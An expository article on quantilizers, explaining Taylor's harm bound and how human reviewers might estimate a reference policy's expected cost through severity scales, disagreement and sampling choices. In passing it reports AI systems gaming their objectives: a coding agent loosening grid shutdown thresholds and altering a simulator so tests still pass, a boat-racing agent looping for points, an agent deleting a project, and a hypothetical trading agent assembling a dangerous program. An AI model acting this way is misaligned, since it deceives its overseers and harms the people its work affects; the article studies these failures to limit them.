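# Judging the expected harm of a quantilizer's reference policy when the true cost function is unknown

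## What the quantilizer's guarantee needs to know about harm

A quantilizer is an artificial agent designed to limit how hard it pursues its goal. A maximizer, the usual model of an ideal agent, scores every available action and takes the best one. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the best-scoring part of a distribution over actions that its designers consider fairly ordinary, such as the actions a person in the same position might take. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the design in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI and ethics.

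Taylor proved that a quantilizer causes, in expectation, at most a fixed multiple of the harm that its starting distribution causes. The multiple depends only on how selective the quantilizer is, so anyone can compute it without knowing anything about harm. But calculating the bound also requires knowing the starting distribution's expected harm. Nobody has written down a full measure of the harm an action does, so people have to judge harm by looking at actions, and it is far from obvious that their judgments can substitute for the expected harm in the theorem.

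### Why not simply maximize

Designers give an agent a stated utility U, a score that they can write down or train into a model, but U rarely covers everything they care about. MIRI's *New paper*, which announces Taylor's work, gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it crashes the market. Milder failures of this kind have already happened. Carey (2019) describes one in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, where a learning system playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners maximized its score by driving in a small circle to hit the same boost repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

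An omission from U may do little damage until something optimizes U. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent whose score includes only some of the attributes people care about, in a world where physical limits force trade-offs among them. If the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because the agent could convert any remaining amount into a higher score. In the paper's example, the designers of a recommendation system care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. When the score includes only the first two, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same thing eventually happens whichever two attributes the designers choose.

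Listing every attribute would not be enough. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) objected that this model covers only scores that omit an attribute. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) then studied scores that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates, and found that maximizing them can still lead to an outcome people value very little. The paper's restaurant agent, trained to pursue both meals served and customer satisfaction, may give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

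Cross and colleagues' simplest case is a railway junction with four possible settings. The operators value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a collision, at zero. A score that copies the first three values but rates the collision at 1.0 is right about three of the four settings, yet a maximizer using it chooses the collision every time. Picking a setting at random would cause the collision a quarter of the time. Cross and colleagues prove that when people regard no outcome as perfect, one wrong entry in a table of any size is enough to allow this kind of failure. These results show that such scores exist, but the model gives no probability that training would produce one, and Cross and colleagues expect the most natural close copies of human values to turn out well.

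In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that designers cannot in practice write a score with no such entries for a sufficiently capable maximizer. A safe score would have to identify good outcomes and supply fallbacks for every situation in which those outcomes are out of reach. For a coding agent, a single outcome might take terabytes to describe, and there might be millions or billions of fallbacks. Their main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other, which is surely too strong. They argue that generalizing across similar outcomes would not help much, but their argument covers only a stylized special case.

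The other half of Marklund and colleagues' result matters more for quantilizers. In their model, random or simple behavior is safe because doing great damage takes skill. A coding agent that acts at random on an electricity grid's software will struggle to get even one change accepted. An agent that maximizes a score based on the number of outages may loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its tests still pass. They prove that some intermediate amount of optimization, kept close to the safe starting behavior, does better than the starting behavior itself. Quantilizing is one way to keep an agent close to that behavior.

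### The definition and the proof

The starting distribution is the reference policy, written γ, which some authors call the base distribution. The number q, between 0 and 1, sets how selective the agent is. A q-quantilizer ranks the actions by U from best to worst and keeps the top ones until their total probability under γ reaches q. If including all of an action's probability would push the total past q, it keeps only enough to reach q. It then divides the kept probabilities by q so that they add up to one. At q = 1 the agent imitates γ. As q shrinks toward zero, the agent approaches a maximizer limited to actions that γ might have produced.

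Write Q for the resulting distribution and c(a) for the true cost of action a, a number of zero or more that measures the harm the action really does. The guarantee is

E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c] / q.

The proof takes two steps. Every action above the cut has probability γ(a)/q under Q, the action at the cut has at most that, and the actions below it have none. So Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. Multiply both sides by c(a) and add up over all actions:

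E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ γ(a)c(a)/q = E_γ[c] / q.

Nothing in the argument requires anyone to know c.

Suppose γ gives equal chances to 1,000 actions, of which two cost 50 each and the rest cost nothing. The expected cost of γ is 2 × 50 / 1,000 = 0.1. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 draws from the ten actions that U ranks highest. If both harmful actions are among the ten, its expected cost is 2 × 50 / 10 = 10, which is 100 times the expected cost of γ and the most the bound allows. With one harmful action in the top ten, the expected cost is 5, and with none it is zero. If a harmful action ranks first, a maximizer incurs a cost of 50 with certainty. The quantilizer's worst case is plausible because U leaves the harm out, so an action that gains something by causing harm can rank highly.

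The multiplication step works only because c(a) is never negative. Suppose one of the 1,000 actions had a hidden harm of 100 and another a hidden benefit of 100. The average cost under γ would be zero, so dividing it by q would give a bound of zero. Yet a quantilizer whose top ten contained the harmful action but not the beneficial one would lose 10 on average. Carey proves more generally that if the unstated part of an action's value can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, every policy other than plain imitation of γ can lose without limit. Taylor avoids this by measuring harm against doing nothing and counting any improvement as zero, a choice that matters when assigning costs. The bound also covers only a single decision, and MIRI warned in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

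### Why the cap on each action matters

Taylor also showed that, for someone who knows nothing about c, no other policy improves on the quantilizer. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ, one maximizes expected U by raising the probability of the best-scoring action to its limit, then that of the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1. This procedure yields the quantilizer. Any other policy under the same limit either has the same expected U or has a lower one because it moves some probability from a better-scoring action to a worse one.

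The guarantee can hold for every possible cost function only if the policy makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does. Suppose a policy S makes some action a* more likely than that, and the cost is 1/γ(a*) for a* and zero for every other action. The expected cost is then 1 under γ and S(a*)/γ(a*) under S, which is more than 1/q. The guarantee therefore fails unless that cost function can be ruled out. If S takes an action that γ never takes, the expected cost under γ doesn't depend on that action's cost, so the expected cost under S has no upper bound.

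Several compromises between imitation and optimization fail this test. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often keep language models close to their pretrained versions during reinforcement learning, and their own model does something similar by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the average difference between two distributions. This average can stay small even when the ratio between one action's new and original probabilities is very large. If an action's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, it becomes 10,000 times as likely, but the divergence need only be about 0.08, where zero means the distributions are identical. Carey makes a related point about agents that choose the single action with the highest weighted sum of reward and resemblance to human behavior. When actions form a continuum, these agents' losses have no bound.

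The quantilizer's advantage depends on total ignorance of the cost. Someone who could rule out some cost functions might find a policy that yields more utility at the same risk.

### From a ratio to an amount

"At most 100 times the cost of γ" is a relative guarantee. It is compatible with any amount of harm. Change the two harmful actions in the example so that they cost 50,000 each, and every line of the proof stays as it was, while the quantilizer's worst expected cost goes from 10 to 10,000. To say how much harm a quantilizer might actually do, one needs a cost bound k, a number that the expected cost of γ does not exceed:

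if E_γ[c] ≤ k, then E_Q[c] ≤ k/q.

This second guarantee is absolute, and its premise is a claim about c. Not knowing c is therefore a problem, although it wasn't for the first guarantee.

The formal literature assumes a value for k. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which extends quantilization to agents that act over many steps, assumes that the unknown cost has an expected value of at most 1 under the reference distribution. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) instead bases its theorem on an assumed limit on how many states are corrupt, meaning that their observed reward is false. Its agent picks at random among states with high observed reward. If 1,000 states qualify and at most ten are corrupt, the agent lands on a corrupt one at most 1% of the time, a bound that depends on the limit of ten.

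Carey gives the assumption about k a name and a rationale. True performance, in Carey's notation, is the sum of an explicit reward U and an implicit reward I that the designer never stated. Human demonstrations follow a distribution D, which plays the part of γ. The demonstrations are *k-adequate* if

E_D[I] ≥ −k,

that is, if the people giving them lose no more than k on average through failures that U leaves out. Where I is never positive, c = −I turns this into E_γ[c] ≤ k, and the quantilizer's expected true performance is at least E_Q[U] − k/q. The rationale comes from teaching. A good teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but must then get it right in the demonstration. So a failure may go unmentioned if the teacher hardly ever commits it, but a teacher who often makes some mistake ought to have put it into the reward.

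This is sensible advice for teachers, but it is weak evidence about a particular reference policy. An average can hide a rare disaster. A mistake that occurs once in 10,000 actions and has a cost of 1,000 adds 0.1 to k, as much as everything in the worked example. Teachers also make mistakes that they never notice, and no norm of good teaching will make the reward account for those. In practice, the reference policy may also be a model trained to imitate people, which can make errors that the people did not.

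Carey's experiments ran into that last difficulty. They used three simulated tasks with a flawed explicit reward and a known true score: a car that must climb out of a valley, a one-legged hopping robot, and a pinball game in which the player can trap the ball between two bumpers to collect points. The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring human attempts, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem describes. In all three tasks they achieved better true scores than agents trained to maximize the explicit reward. The most selective quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, including pinball, the only task whose true score had the ceiling that the theorem requires. The theorem's bound limits losses but does not guarantee a gain over γ.

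The value of k also determines how selective a quantilizer should be. With k = 0.1, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the worst expected cost from 1 to 10. If utility and cost are measured on the same scale, the stated utility must rise by more than 9 for the stricter setting to offer a better guarantee. With k = 0.001, a rise of more than 0.09 would be enough. A designer who is wrong about k by a factor of 100 will choose the wrong q and won't be able to detect the mistake from U.

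### Judged cost and missed cost

The designer can't get k from U, because U leaves out the harms in question. A designer with a formula for c could compute k, but could also subtract c from U and maximize the result, with no need for a quantilizer. Setting k takes much less than a formula, because k is only an upper limit on the average of c over γ. People can draw actions from γ, judge how harmful each one is, and take the mean. They only have to recognize harm in the actions they see, not anticipate every way an action might go wrong. Marklund and colleagues make a similar case for giving feedback while an agent operates, so that the designer doesn't have to specify everything in advance.

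Harm is easier to judge under γ because its actions are fairly ordinary. *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, a post about systems that avoid edge cases, observes that a set of human judgments covers a domain where people can judge confidently, and that a concept learned from those judgments may go wrong outside it. A maximizer tends to choose actions outside this domain, while actions drawn from γ mostly fall inside it. Reviewers can therefore use such draws to estimate γ's expected harm, and multiplying their estimate by 1/q gives a corresponding bound for the quantilizer.

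Training the reviewers' verdicts into U and letting the agent optimize them directly could make its outputs less acceptable. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains that a reward learned from human preferences mixes what people truly find acceptable with spurious features that happened to accompany it in the data, and selection pushes outputs toward wherever the mixture is high. In a small example from the paper, the learned reward looks predictive during training, but optimizing it lowers the rate of acceptable outputs. Using judgments to measure γ applies no such pressure, provided that nobody has already trained γ to please reviewers. A reference policy built from a modern chat model may well have been trained that way.

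Reviewers do not observe c, however. They produce a judged cost ĉ(a), the cost they assign to an action after looking at it. The part of the true cost that lies above their figure is the missed cost,

m(a) = max{0, c(a) − ĉ(a)}.

For every action c(a) ≤ ĉ(a) + m(a), and therefore

E_γ[c] ≤ E_γ[ĉ] + E_γ[m].

A sample of reviewed actions gives an estimate of the first term on the right. The reviewers' records don't show the second term, because a harm the reviewers missed looks the same in them as no harm.

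In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, people might review every action, which removes sampling error, but recognize only one of the two harmful ones. They assign it the correct cost of 50 and judge the other harmless, so the mean judged cost is 0.05. If they use that as k, they will promise that the quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected cost of at most 5, when the true figure may be 10. If they miss both harmful actions, they will set k to zero. The bound k/q is then zero for every q, and a designer who believed it would see no reason not to maximize.

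## Deciding what reviewers should count as cost

Before reviewers can judge a sampled action, they need instructions on what counts as harm and how much. These instructions take the place of the true cost c. The 1/q guarantee holds for every non-negative cost, including whatever cost the instructions define, so it remains true when the instructions are poor but can be irrelevant. For example, if reviewers score only rude wording, the resulting bound won't cover any other kind of harm.

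Taylor's own example of a cost function is a good starting point:

c(a) = max{0, E[V(do nothing)] − E[V(a)]}.

Here V is the true utility, which covers everything people care about, and E is the average over possible outcomes. An action's cost is how much worse it leaves the world, on average, than doing nothing would, or zero if it improves the world. Nobody can compute V, so the instructions must specify in plain language what "doing nothing" means for the task, how far ahead to look, how to quantify a loss, and whose knowledge to use in judging what might happen.

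### Worse than what, and for how long

For many tasks, doing nothing is an obvious baseline for measuring cost. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes a user who asked an AI agent to clean up a software project. The agent ran a cleaning command in a folder with no saved history and deleted every project file. If it had done nothing, the files would still exist, so the cost is the loss of the project.

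But doing nothing is sometimes dangerous. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that an agent driving a car on a highway will probably crash if it stops acting. Suppose the crash has a value of −1,000, and a needless swerve that injures a passenger has a value of −200. Taylor's formula gives the swerve a cost of zero because it is better than the crash. Reviewers who followed the formula literally would assign almost no cost to a terrible driver's actions.

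A competent default makes a better comparison. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) suggest comparing a medicine with a placebo, and a negligent medical decision with standard clinical practice. Raising the baseline never lowers the cost of an action, so a designer who sets it too high will overestimate k, which is safer than underestimating it.

A high baseline turns some failures to help into harms. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Batman has harmed Robin only if the default is that Robin gets the clubs. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter only in a country where waiters expect one. The paper accepts that reasonable people can choose different defaults. Two reviewers using different defaults will give the same action different costs even if they agree on every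 fact, so the instructions should state the default for each kind of task.

The instructions must also specify the starting point for the comparison. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes several ways to penalize an agent's side effects. Comparing the world with its state when the agent started penalizes the agent for changes that would have happened anyway. Another option is to compare each step with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only that step, but this can misjudge a sequence of steps. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and wind through the open door would knock over a vase. Step-by-step scoring penalizes the agent for the vase as soon as the door opens, even if the agent then closes it. If the agent does close the door, a reviewer who compares the whole trip with no trip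 sees that the vase is unbroken. If the quantilizer chooses among plans for whole trips, reviewers should score whole trips.

If the agent leaves the door open, the vase may not fall until hours later, and a reviewer who stops looking when the agent leaves will record no harm. Reviewers who look at a longer period will catch more delayed harm, but with no time limit they would have to count consequences of every action that nobody can trace.

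### When harms and benefits cancel out

The floor of zero in Taylor's formula stops a good action from offsetting a bad one. But the formula still lets harms and benefits offset each other within a single action, since it averages over outcomes before applying the floor.

Richens and colleagues instead apply the floor to each outcome, which never gives a lower cost than applying it to the average. In their main example, half the patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive with either treatment. Both treatments improve the average outcome, so Taylor's formula gives both a cost of zero. But half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it, so Richens and colleagues assign it a harm of 0.1 and treatment 1 a harm of zero.

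Doctors prefer treatment 1 for ethical reasons, but for a quantilizer the choice between the two measures also depends on information. As long as "give treatment 2" is one action, the quantilizer gets the cures and the deaths together. If it can tell which patients the treatment would kill, treating those patients and treating the others are different actions. It can then choose one without the other, so an average over all patients no longer limits the harm.

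Taylor raised an extreme version of this problem. Because of butterfly effects, in which tiny changes grow into large ones, most ordinary actions might turn out either very good or very bad, and a superintelligent agent might be able to predict which. For example, γ might choose equally often between two actions that a reviewer can't tell apart, one worth 100 less than doing nothing and the other worth 100 more. The reviewer's best estimate for each is (−100 + 100)/2 = 0, so the reviewer judges both actions, and therefore γ, to have zero cost. Imitating γ would do no harm on balance, but the true costs of the two actions are 100 and 0, which average 50. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 keeps only one of the actions. If it can tell them apart and U favors the bad one, it will pick that one every time, at a cost of 100. The theorem still holds, since 50/0.5 = 100, but setting k to zero was a mistake.

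Ordinary actions may well have effects like these. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) consider someone driving to the supermarket for milk. The trip slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes the egg, and so which person is born. That person will go on to drive, which may cause some fatal accidents and prevent others. They think the deaths caused and averted could eventually run into the thousands or even millions. They argue that anyone who refuses to offset harms with benefits should therefore do as little as possible, a conclusion they consider absurd.

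Reviewers who counted every remote harm in full would get a useless k. Suppose each ordinary action eventually causes one early death or prevents one, with equal chances. If reviewers count only the deaths caused, the expected cost of γ is half a death per action. With q = 0.01, the bound is 50 deaths, although no action causes more than one. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in chaotic environments, where any action leads to a world unlike the baseline. The better an agent predicts the details of that world, the more side effects every action seems to have.

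Philosophers disagree about whether the argument defeats the ordinary view that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Unruh, for instance, defends that view in a doctoral thesis. But a quantilizer's designers face the problem either way, because their reason for refusing to offset harms is mathematical. Quantilizing can multiply γ's harms without preserving its benefits.

Reviewers can reasonably leave out remote effects that neither they nor the quantilizer can predict. The quantilizer's ranking has no systematic connection with those effects, so good and bad ones should be about equally common among the actions it keeps. An effect that the quantilizer can predict belongs in the cost even if no reviewer could foresee it. Any time limit in the reviewers' instructions therefore assumes that the quantilizer cannot predict effects beyond that limit. Designers have to test this assumption by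 studying the quantilizer, because the reviewers' scores contain no evidence about it.

### If reviewers report only the net effect

The implicit reward I is the part of an action's value that U omits. When I can be positive, k limits only the average net loss under γ. Carey found that what a designer can still guarantee in this case depends on the range of I.

Suppose first that I never exceeds some ceiling B. Then B − I is never negative, so it behaves like a cost, and its average under γ is at most B + k. Quantilizing multiplies that average by at most 1/q. Rearranging gives

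E_Q[U + I] ≥ E_Q[U] − k/q − B(1 − q)/q.

The last term is the extra loss the guarantee must allow when benefits can offset harms. In the example with two actions, k = 0, B = 100 and q = 0.5, so the guarantee allows a hidden loss of 100, exactly what the quantilizer incurs. Quantilizing still gives the best guarantee available in this case, but the extra term grows quickly as q falls. In the earlier case of 1,000 actions with one hidden harm of 100 and one hidden benefit of 100, a designer who sets q = 0.01 and knows only the net average and the ceiling must allow for a loss of 9,900. If reviewers apply the floor to each action, the average cost is 0.1 and the bound is 10.

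The result is different when I has a lower limit, −L, but no upper limit. Since no action can lose more than L, choosing the action with the highest U guarantees at least max U − L. Imitating γ guarantees E_γ[U] − k. Carey proves that no strategy has a better guarantee than the better of these two, so quantilizing at an intermediate q can't improve the worst case.

When I has no limit in either direction, only imitating γ keeps any guarantee, because any other policy makes some action more likely than γ does and another less likely. If the first action has a huge hidden loss and the second has an offsetting gain, the average under γ is unchanged, but the policy's expected loss can be arbitrarily large. An agent with wide influence could plausibly face hidden gains and losses with no useful limit, so the floor is necessary in that case. Its drawback is that the quantilizer may lose benefits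 that γ's ordinary actions bring but U omits, and a bound on cost relative to doing nothing will not include that loss.

### Putting numbers on severity

Many evaluations grade harm on a short scale. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) grades medical answers from 0 to 5, using written examples to define the levels. Telling a patient to stop taking insulin is a 5, and suggesting an over-the-counter saline rinse is a 1. The examples help graders use the scale consistently, but the levels only rank harms, so the paper uses the most severe category present in an answer as the overall score instead of adding the categories up.

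Averaging these levels is no more legitimate than adding them, which is a problem because k bounds an average. Suppose ten of 1,000 sampled answers are at level 1, one is at level 5 and the rest are at 0. The average level is 0.015, and the level-1 answers account for two thirds of it. If the true cost of a level-1 harm is 1 and that of a level-5 harm is 10,000, the average cost is about 10, nearly all of it from the level-5 answer. The instructions therefore need to assign a cost to each level, and the cost assigned to the top level may determine most of k.

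A scale with a fixed maximum creates another problem. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked people to rate requests to an AI from 0 to 100, with a question about the weather in Seattle at one end and a question about how to traffic children at the other. This works well for comparing opinions. But if reviewers use the scale to measure cost and score a mild harm at 1, they can give a harm 1,000 times worse at most 100, and the rest of its cost is missed.

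Some harms are hard to place on one scale. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a test of language models for harms to disabled people, rates severity separately by how urgently someone must respond, the legal consequences and the harm to the person. Dangerous physical advice may have no legal consequences, and someone can be denied the right to vote without being in physical danger. A quantilizer's designers don't have to merge such ratings. The theorem covers every cost function at once, so they can set a separate k for each kind of harm and get a separate bound.

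### Harms with no place on the form

A list of harm categories makes reviewers more consistent, but harms they notice can go unrecorded if they fit no category. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders, using test conversations for a Singapore coffee brand. A language model judged the conversations, and people read the transcripts to check its judgments. The model could score only three things: whether the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice, and personalized the service. People confirmed 30 recurring defect patterns, and 15 fit none of these categories, including losing track of the cart, mishandling the customer's confirmation and mishandling allergies.

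The judge often described the defects correctly. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about confirmations or the cart, but it scored 113 of those 114 as "brand voice". In one scenario, a customer with dairy in the cart mentions a dairy allergy just before confirming the order, and the judge filed this under brand voice too.

This evidence comes from one company and one automated judge, a keyword search sorted the notes by subject, and the test conversations overrepresented complicated orders. A human reviewer would be more likely to object to a form with no suitable category, but the objection would affect k only if somebody read it and turned it into a cost. If the instructions assign 1 to a lapse in tone and 50 to a wrong order, every wrong order filed as a lapse in tone has a missed cost of 49. Reviewing more actions with the same form repeats the error.

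Zhang and colleagues recommend adding the missing categories, though they expect this to do more to correct the labels than to help the judge find defects that unfold over several turns. Reviewers also need a category for other harms, with its own severity score, because no list will be complete. Looking for harms before writing the list helps. Kim and colleagues drew their categories from hands-on testing and from five workshops with more than 100 people with disabilities. One category covers answers that reinforce a harmful pattern. For example, someone afraid to leave the house might ask for everything that could go wrong outside and get a thorough answer, which a reviewer without that category may consider good.

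### When reviewers disagree

Reviewers given the same instructions often disagree. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people labeled 160 records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe, and agreed on 128, or 80%. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), three annotators who had the full definitions were unanimous about the safety of 70 out of 84 agent actions. Agreement can be higher when the rules are explicit. In *AgentBoundary*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) built tasks that clearly permitted or forbade an action, and repeated human checks of the tasks matched 92% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the check.

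Degrees of harm are harder to agree on. In *FIGS* (2026), a study of flattering and overly agreeable chatbots, trained raters chose the same level on a four-point scale only 53–55% of the time, though they were within one level of each other more than 90% of the time. If each level stands for ten times the cost of the one below, even a one-level difference changes an action's cost tenfold.

Some disagreements between reviewers are oversights. When two people independently checked 80 of the ordering agent's conversations for Zhang and colleagues, one found 15 with defects and the other found 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one had caught a real defect that the other had missed. Other disagreements reflect different values or experience. Li and colleagues had 100 people rate the same 150 requests and found the most disagreement at middle to high levels of harm. People with more experience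 of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Such traits explained much less of the variation than the content of the requests. In Kim and colleagues' study, reviewers agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping and least about pity.

The way a designer combines the scores can matter as much as the instructions. Two reviewers judged each of 525 answers for Kim and colleagues and disagreed about 143. *X-AgentRed* (2026), which searches for ordinary requests that lead agents into harm, used two language models as judges. If every harmful action has a cost of 1, the share that counts as harmful is also the average judged cost:

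| Rule | Kim and colleagues | *X-AgentRed*, tests of Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Count harm only if both flag it | 13% | 7.6% |
| Average the two verdicts | 26% | 18.0% |
| Count harm if either flags it | 40% | 28.4% |

Kim and colleagues had a fifth rater settle the disputes, which gave 23.6%. This produces a single answer, but the result depends on that rater's standard wherever the others disagree.

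Averaging reviewers' scores dilutes a harm that only some of them recognize. If one reviewer in ten gives an action a cost of 100 and the others give it zero, the average is 10, which is a serious understatement if the one reviewer noticed something real. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar objection to majority votes, which can erase minority views and mismeasure harm to the people most exposed to it. Taking the highest score for each action keeps the full 100, and it never misses more cost than averaging does.

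Taking the highest score also keeps every false alarm. Suppose ten reviewers each wrongly assign a cost of 50 to 1% of harmless actions, independently. If nearly all of γ's actions are harmless, averaging adds about 0.5 to k, while taking the highest score adds about 4.8. At q = 0.01, these errors raise the quantilizer's bound by about 50 with averaging and about 480 with the highest score. Adding reviewers makes this worse, and with n reviewers the highest score can give a k up to n times as large as averaging does. A designer may respond by choosing a larger q, which gives up much of the benefit of quantilizing.

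When reviewers notice the same things but judge them by different values, designers have a less conservative option. Each reviewer's scores define a cost function, and the theorem applies to each function separately. Designers can calculate the average cost of γ under each reviewer's scores and set k to the largest average. The quantilizer's expected cost is then at most k/q by every reviewer's standard. In the *X-AgentRed* tests of Claude Opus 4.8, one judge found harm in 16.4% of cases and the other in 19.6%, so this method gives 19.6%, compared with 28.4% for taking the higher verdict in each case. It doesn't protect against oversights, because a harm that one reviewer catches and another misses counts only in the first reviewer's average. Designers therefore need to ask reviewers why they disagreed before deciding how to combine their scores.

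## Choosing which actions the reviewers see

Reviewers can't bound a quantilizer's harm if they look at the wrong actions, even if their instructions are perfect. The bound k limits the average cost over γ, so the sample has to come from γ, and each item in it has to be the kind of thing the quantilizer chooses between. This is easy to arrange for an agent that makes one isolated decision. But most useful agents act many times, and their reference policy is usually a model of people, not the people themselves. Designers therefore have to decide what counts as one action and whose actions to sample. They could also show reviewers the actions the quantilizer proposes instead of a sample from γ.

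### A step, a run or a policy

An agent that trades shares for a year takes many thousands of steps. Reviewers could judge single steps, which is quick, or whole runs. Taylor used a small example to show that the quantilizer's guarantee depends on this choice.

Suppose an agent plays two separate games. In each game, it picks a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. γ picks both numbers uniformly at random. If the agent quantilizes each game separately with q = 0.125, it picks each number uniformly between 0.875 and 1. Under γ, both numbers fall in that range with probability 0.125 × 0.125 = 1/64. If only such pairs do harm, the agent's expected cost is 64 times that of γ, although 1/q is only 8.

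Quantilizing the pair as a single action brings the factor back to 8. The best-scoring 12.5% of pairs are those that sum to at least 1.5, and they form a triangle with an area of 1/8. The harmful corner fills an eighth of that triangle, so the agent lands there one time in eight. Its total utility is also lower, averaging about 1.67 compared with 1.88 when it quantilizes each game separately. Over n steps, separate quantilizing can multiply the cost by (1/q)ⁿ, which is more than a million after 20 steps even with q = 0.5.

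The problem disappears if the costs of the two games simply add up. Write c₁ and c₂ for them. The theorem applies to each game, so the expected total is at most

E_γ[c₁]/q + E_γ[c₂]/q = E_γ[c₁ + c₂]/q.

Reviewers could then judge single steps, and the designer could add up the average costs.

Taylor's share-trading example shows how badly that assumption can fail. An agent buys or sells one Google share every minute, and γ chooses between buying and selling with equal probability. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. An agent that sold at the right minutes could write and launch a dangerous AI. Since γ makes each of the required trades half the time, the agent is only twice as likely as γ to make any one of them. If costs added up, the agent would be at most twice as costly as γ, but γ would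 produce the whole sequence with a probability of one in 2^1,000,000.

A reviewer who gives each of those trades a cost of zero has made no mistake, because the harm depends on the whole sequence. Taylor noted that quantilizing each trade separately would not produce this particular sequence, and thought this approach was usually safe, but left open what assumption weaker than full additivity would justify it.

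Additive costs are necessary for step-by-step review, but they are not always sufficient. In Taylor's games, nothing the agent does in one affects the other, whereas the steps of a real task change the situation in which later steps happen. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets insulin doses and is scored by a measure that puts too much weight on the price of insulin. A policy that tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy looks almost the same dose by dose, but its patients' glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range. Reviewers who judge doses from the reference policy will rarely see a patient in that condition, so their average is poor evidence of what happens to such patients.

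Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. When the penalty was based only on the doses chosen at each step, even the best setting left patients no better off than under the reference policy. When it was based on how often each policy reached each combination of glucose level and dose, training closed most of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true score. A similar limit would work for quantilizers, because if the total cost is the sum of the costs at each step, and the agent reaches no combination of situation and action more than r times as often as γ does, its total cost is at most r times that of γ.

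Such limits can also block improvements. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in simple grid worlds: a safe starting policy, one that exploited a flaw in the score, and one trained on the true score. In many cases, the policy trained on the true score did not rank above both of the others at any penalty weight.

Reviewing whole runs catches harms that depend on a sequence, but it gives far fewer samples. A million trades, collected over nearly two years, provide a million samples of single steps but only one of a full sequence. Carey goes further and treats an entire policy, a rule for acting in every situation, as the "action" that the quantilizer chooses. Reviewers can judge a policy only by the runs it produces. If costs add up across runs, they can estimate the average cost by judging one run from each of many randomly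 drawn policies. That won't work for a fault that does harm only when it recurs in thousands of runs.

People will probably use the agent again after each unit, however large, so designers have to assume at some level that the total cost is the sum of the units' costs. This assumption is more plausible for tasks done for unrelated customers than for steps of one task. Clearing the agent's memory after each task makes it even more plausible, although in Taylor's example another computer kept the record.

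### People or a model of people

The most direct reference policy is a group of people doing the task. A single person in one exact situation takes only one action, so an excellent predictor of that person would put nearly all its probability on that action and leave a quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Designers can get more variety by pooling many people or by varying small details, such as the order of the options in a list. The reviewers' sample of actions then has to come from the same pool.

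It also helps if these people had no reason to try to raise U. Suppose that U is students' test scores and γ consists of teachers whose pay depends on those scores. Picking at random from the best-scoring teachers works well if only a limited part of their scores is counterfeit. But *When to use quantilization* raises the possibility that all of the teachers already exploit the measure as far as they can, in which case the cost of γ would be high even before quantilizing.

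A quantilizer with q = 0.01 needs about 100 candidate actions for each decision. People can rarely supply that many, so designers are likely to train a model to imitate people and sample from it, so the model becomes γ. Reviews of people's actions bound the expected cost under the people's distribution, τ, but this bound carries over to γ only if the model makes no action much more likely than people do. If γ(a) ≤ r·τ(a) for every action a, then E_γ[c] ≤ r·E_τ[c], by the same multiplication as in the proof of the theorem. No r satisfies this condition if the model gives any probability to an action that people never take.

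Ordinary training does little to prevent this. It penalizes a model heavily for giving too little probability to what people do, but only slightly for giving some to what they never do. A model that copies people perfectly 99% of the time and otherwise does things no person would do has a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from people of only about 0.01, measured in the direction that training minimizes. Yet if the inhuman actions score highest on U, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes only those actions.

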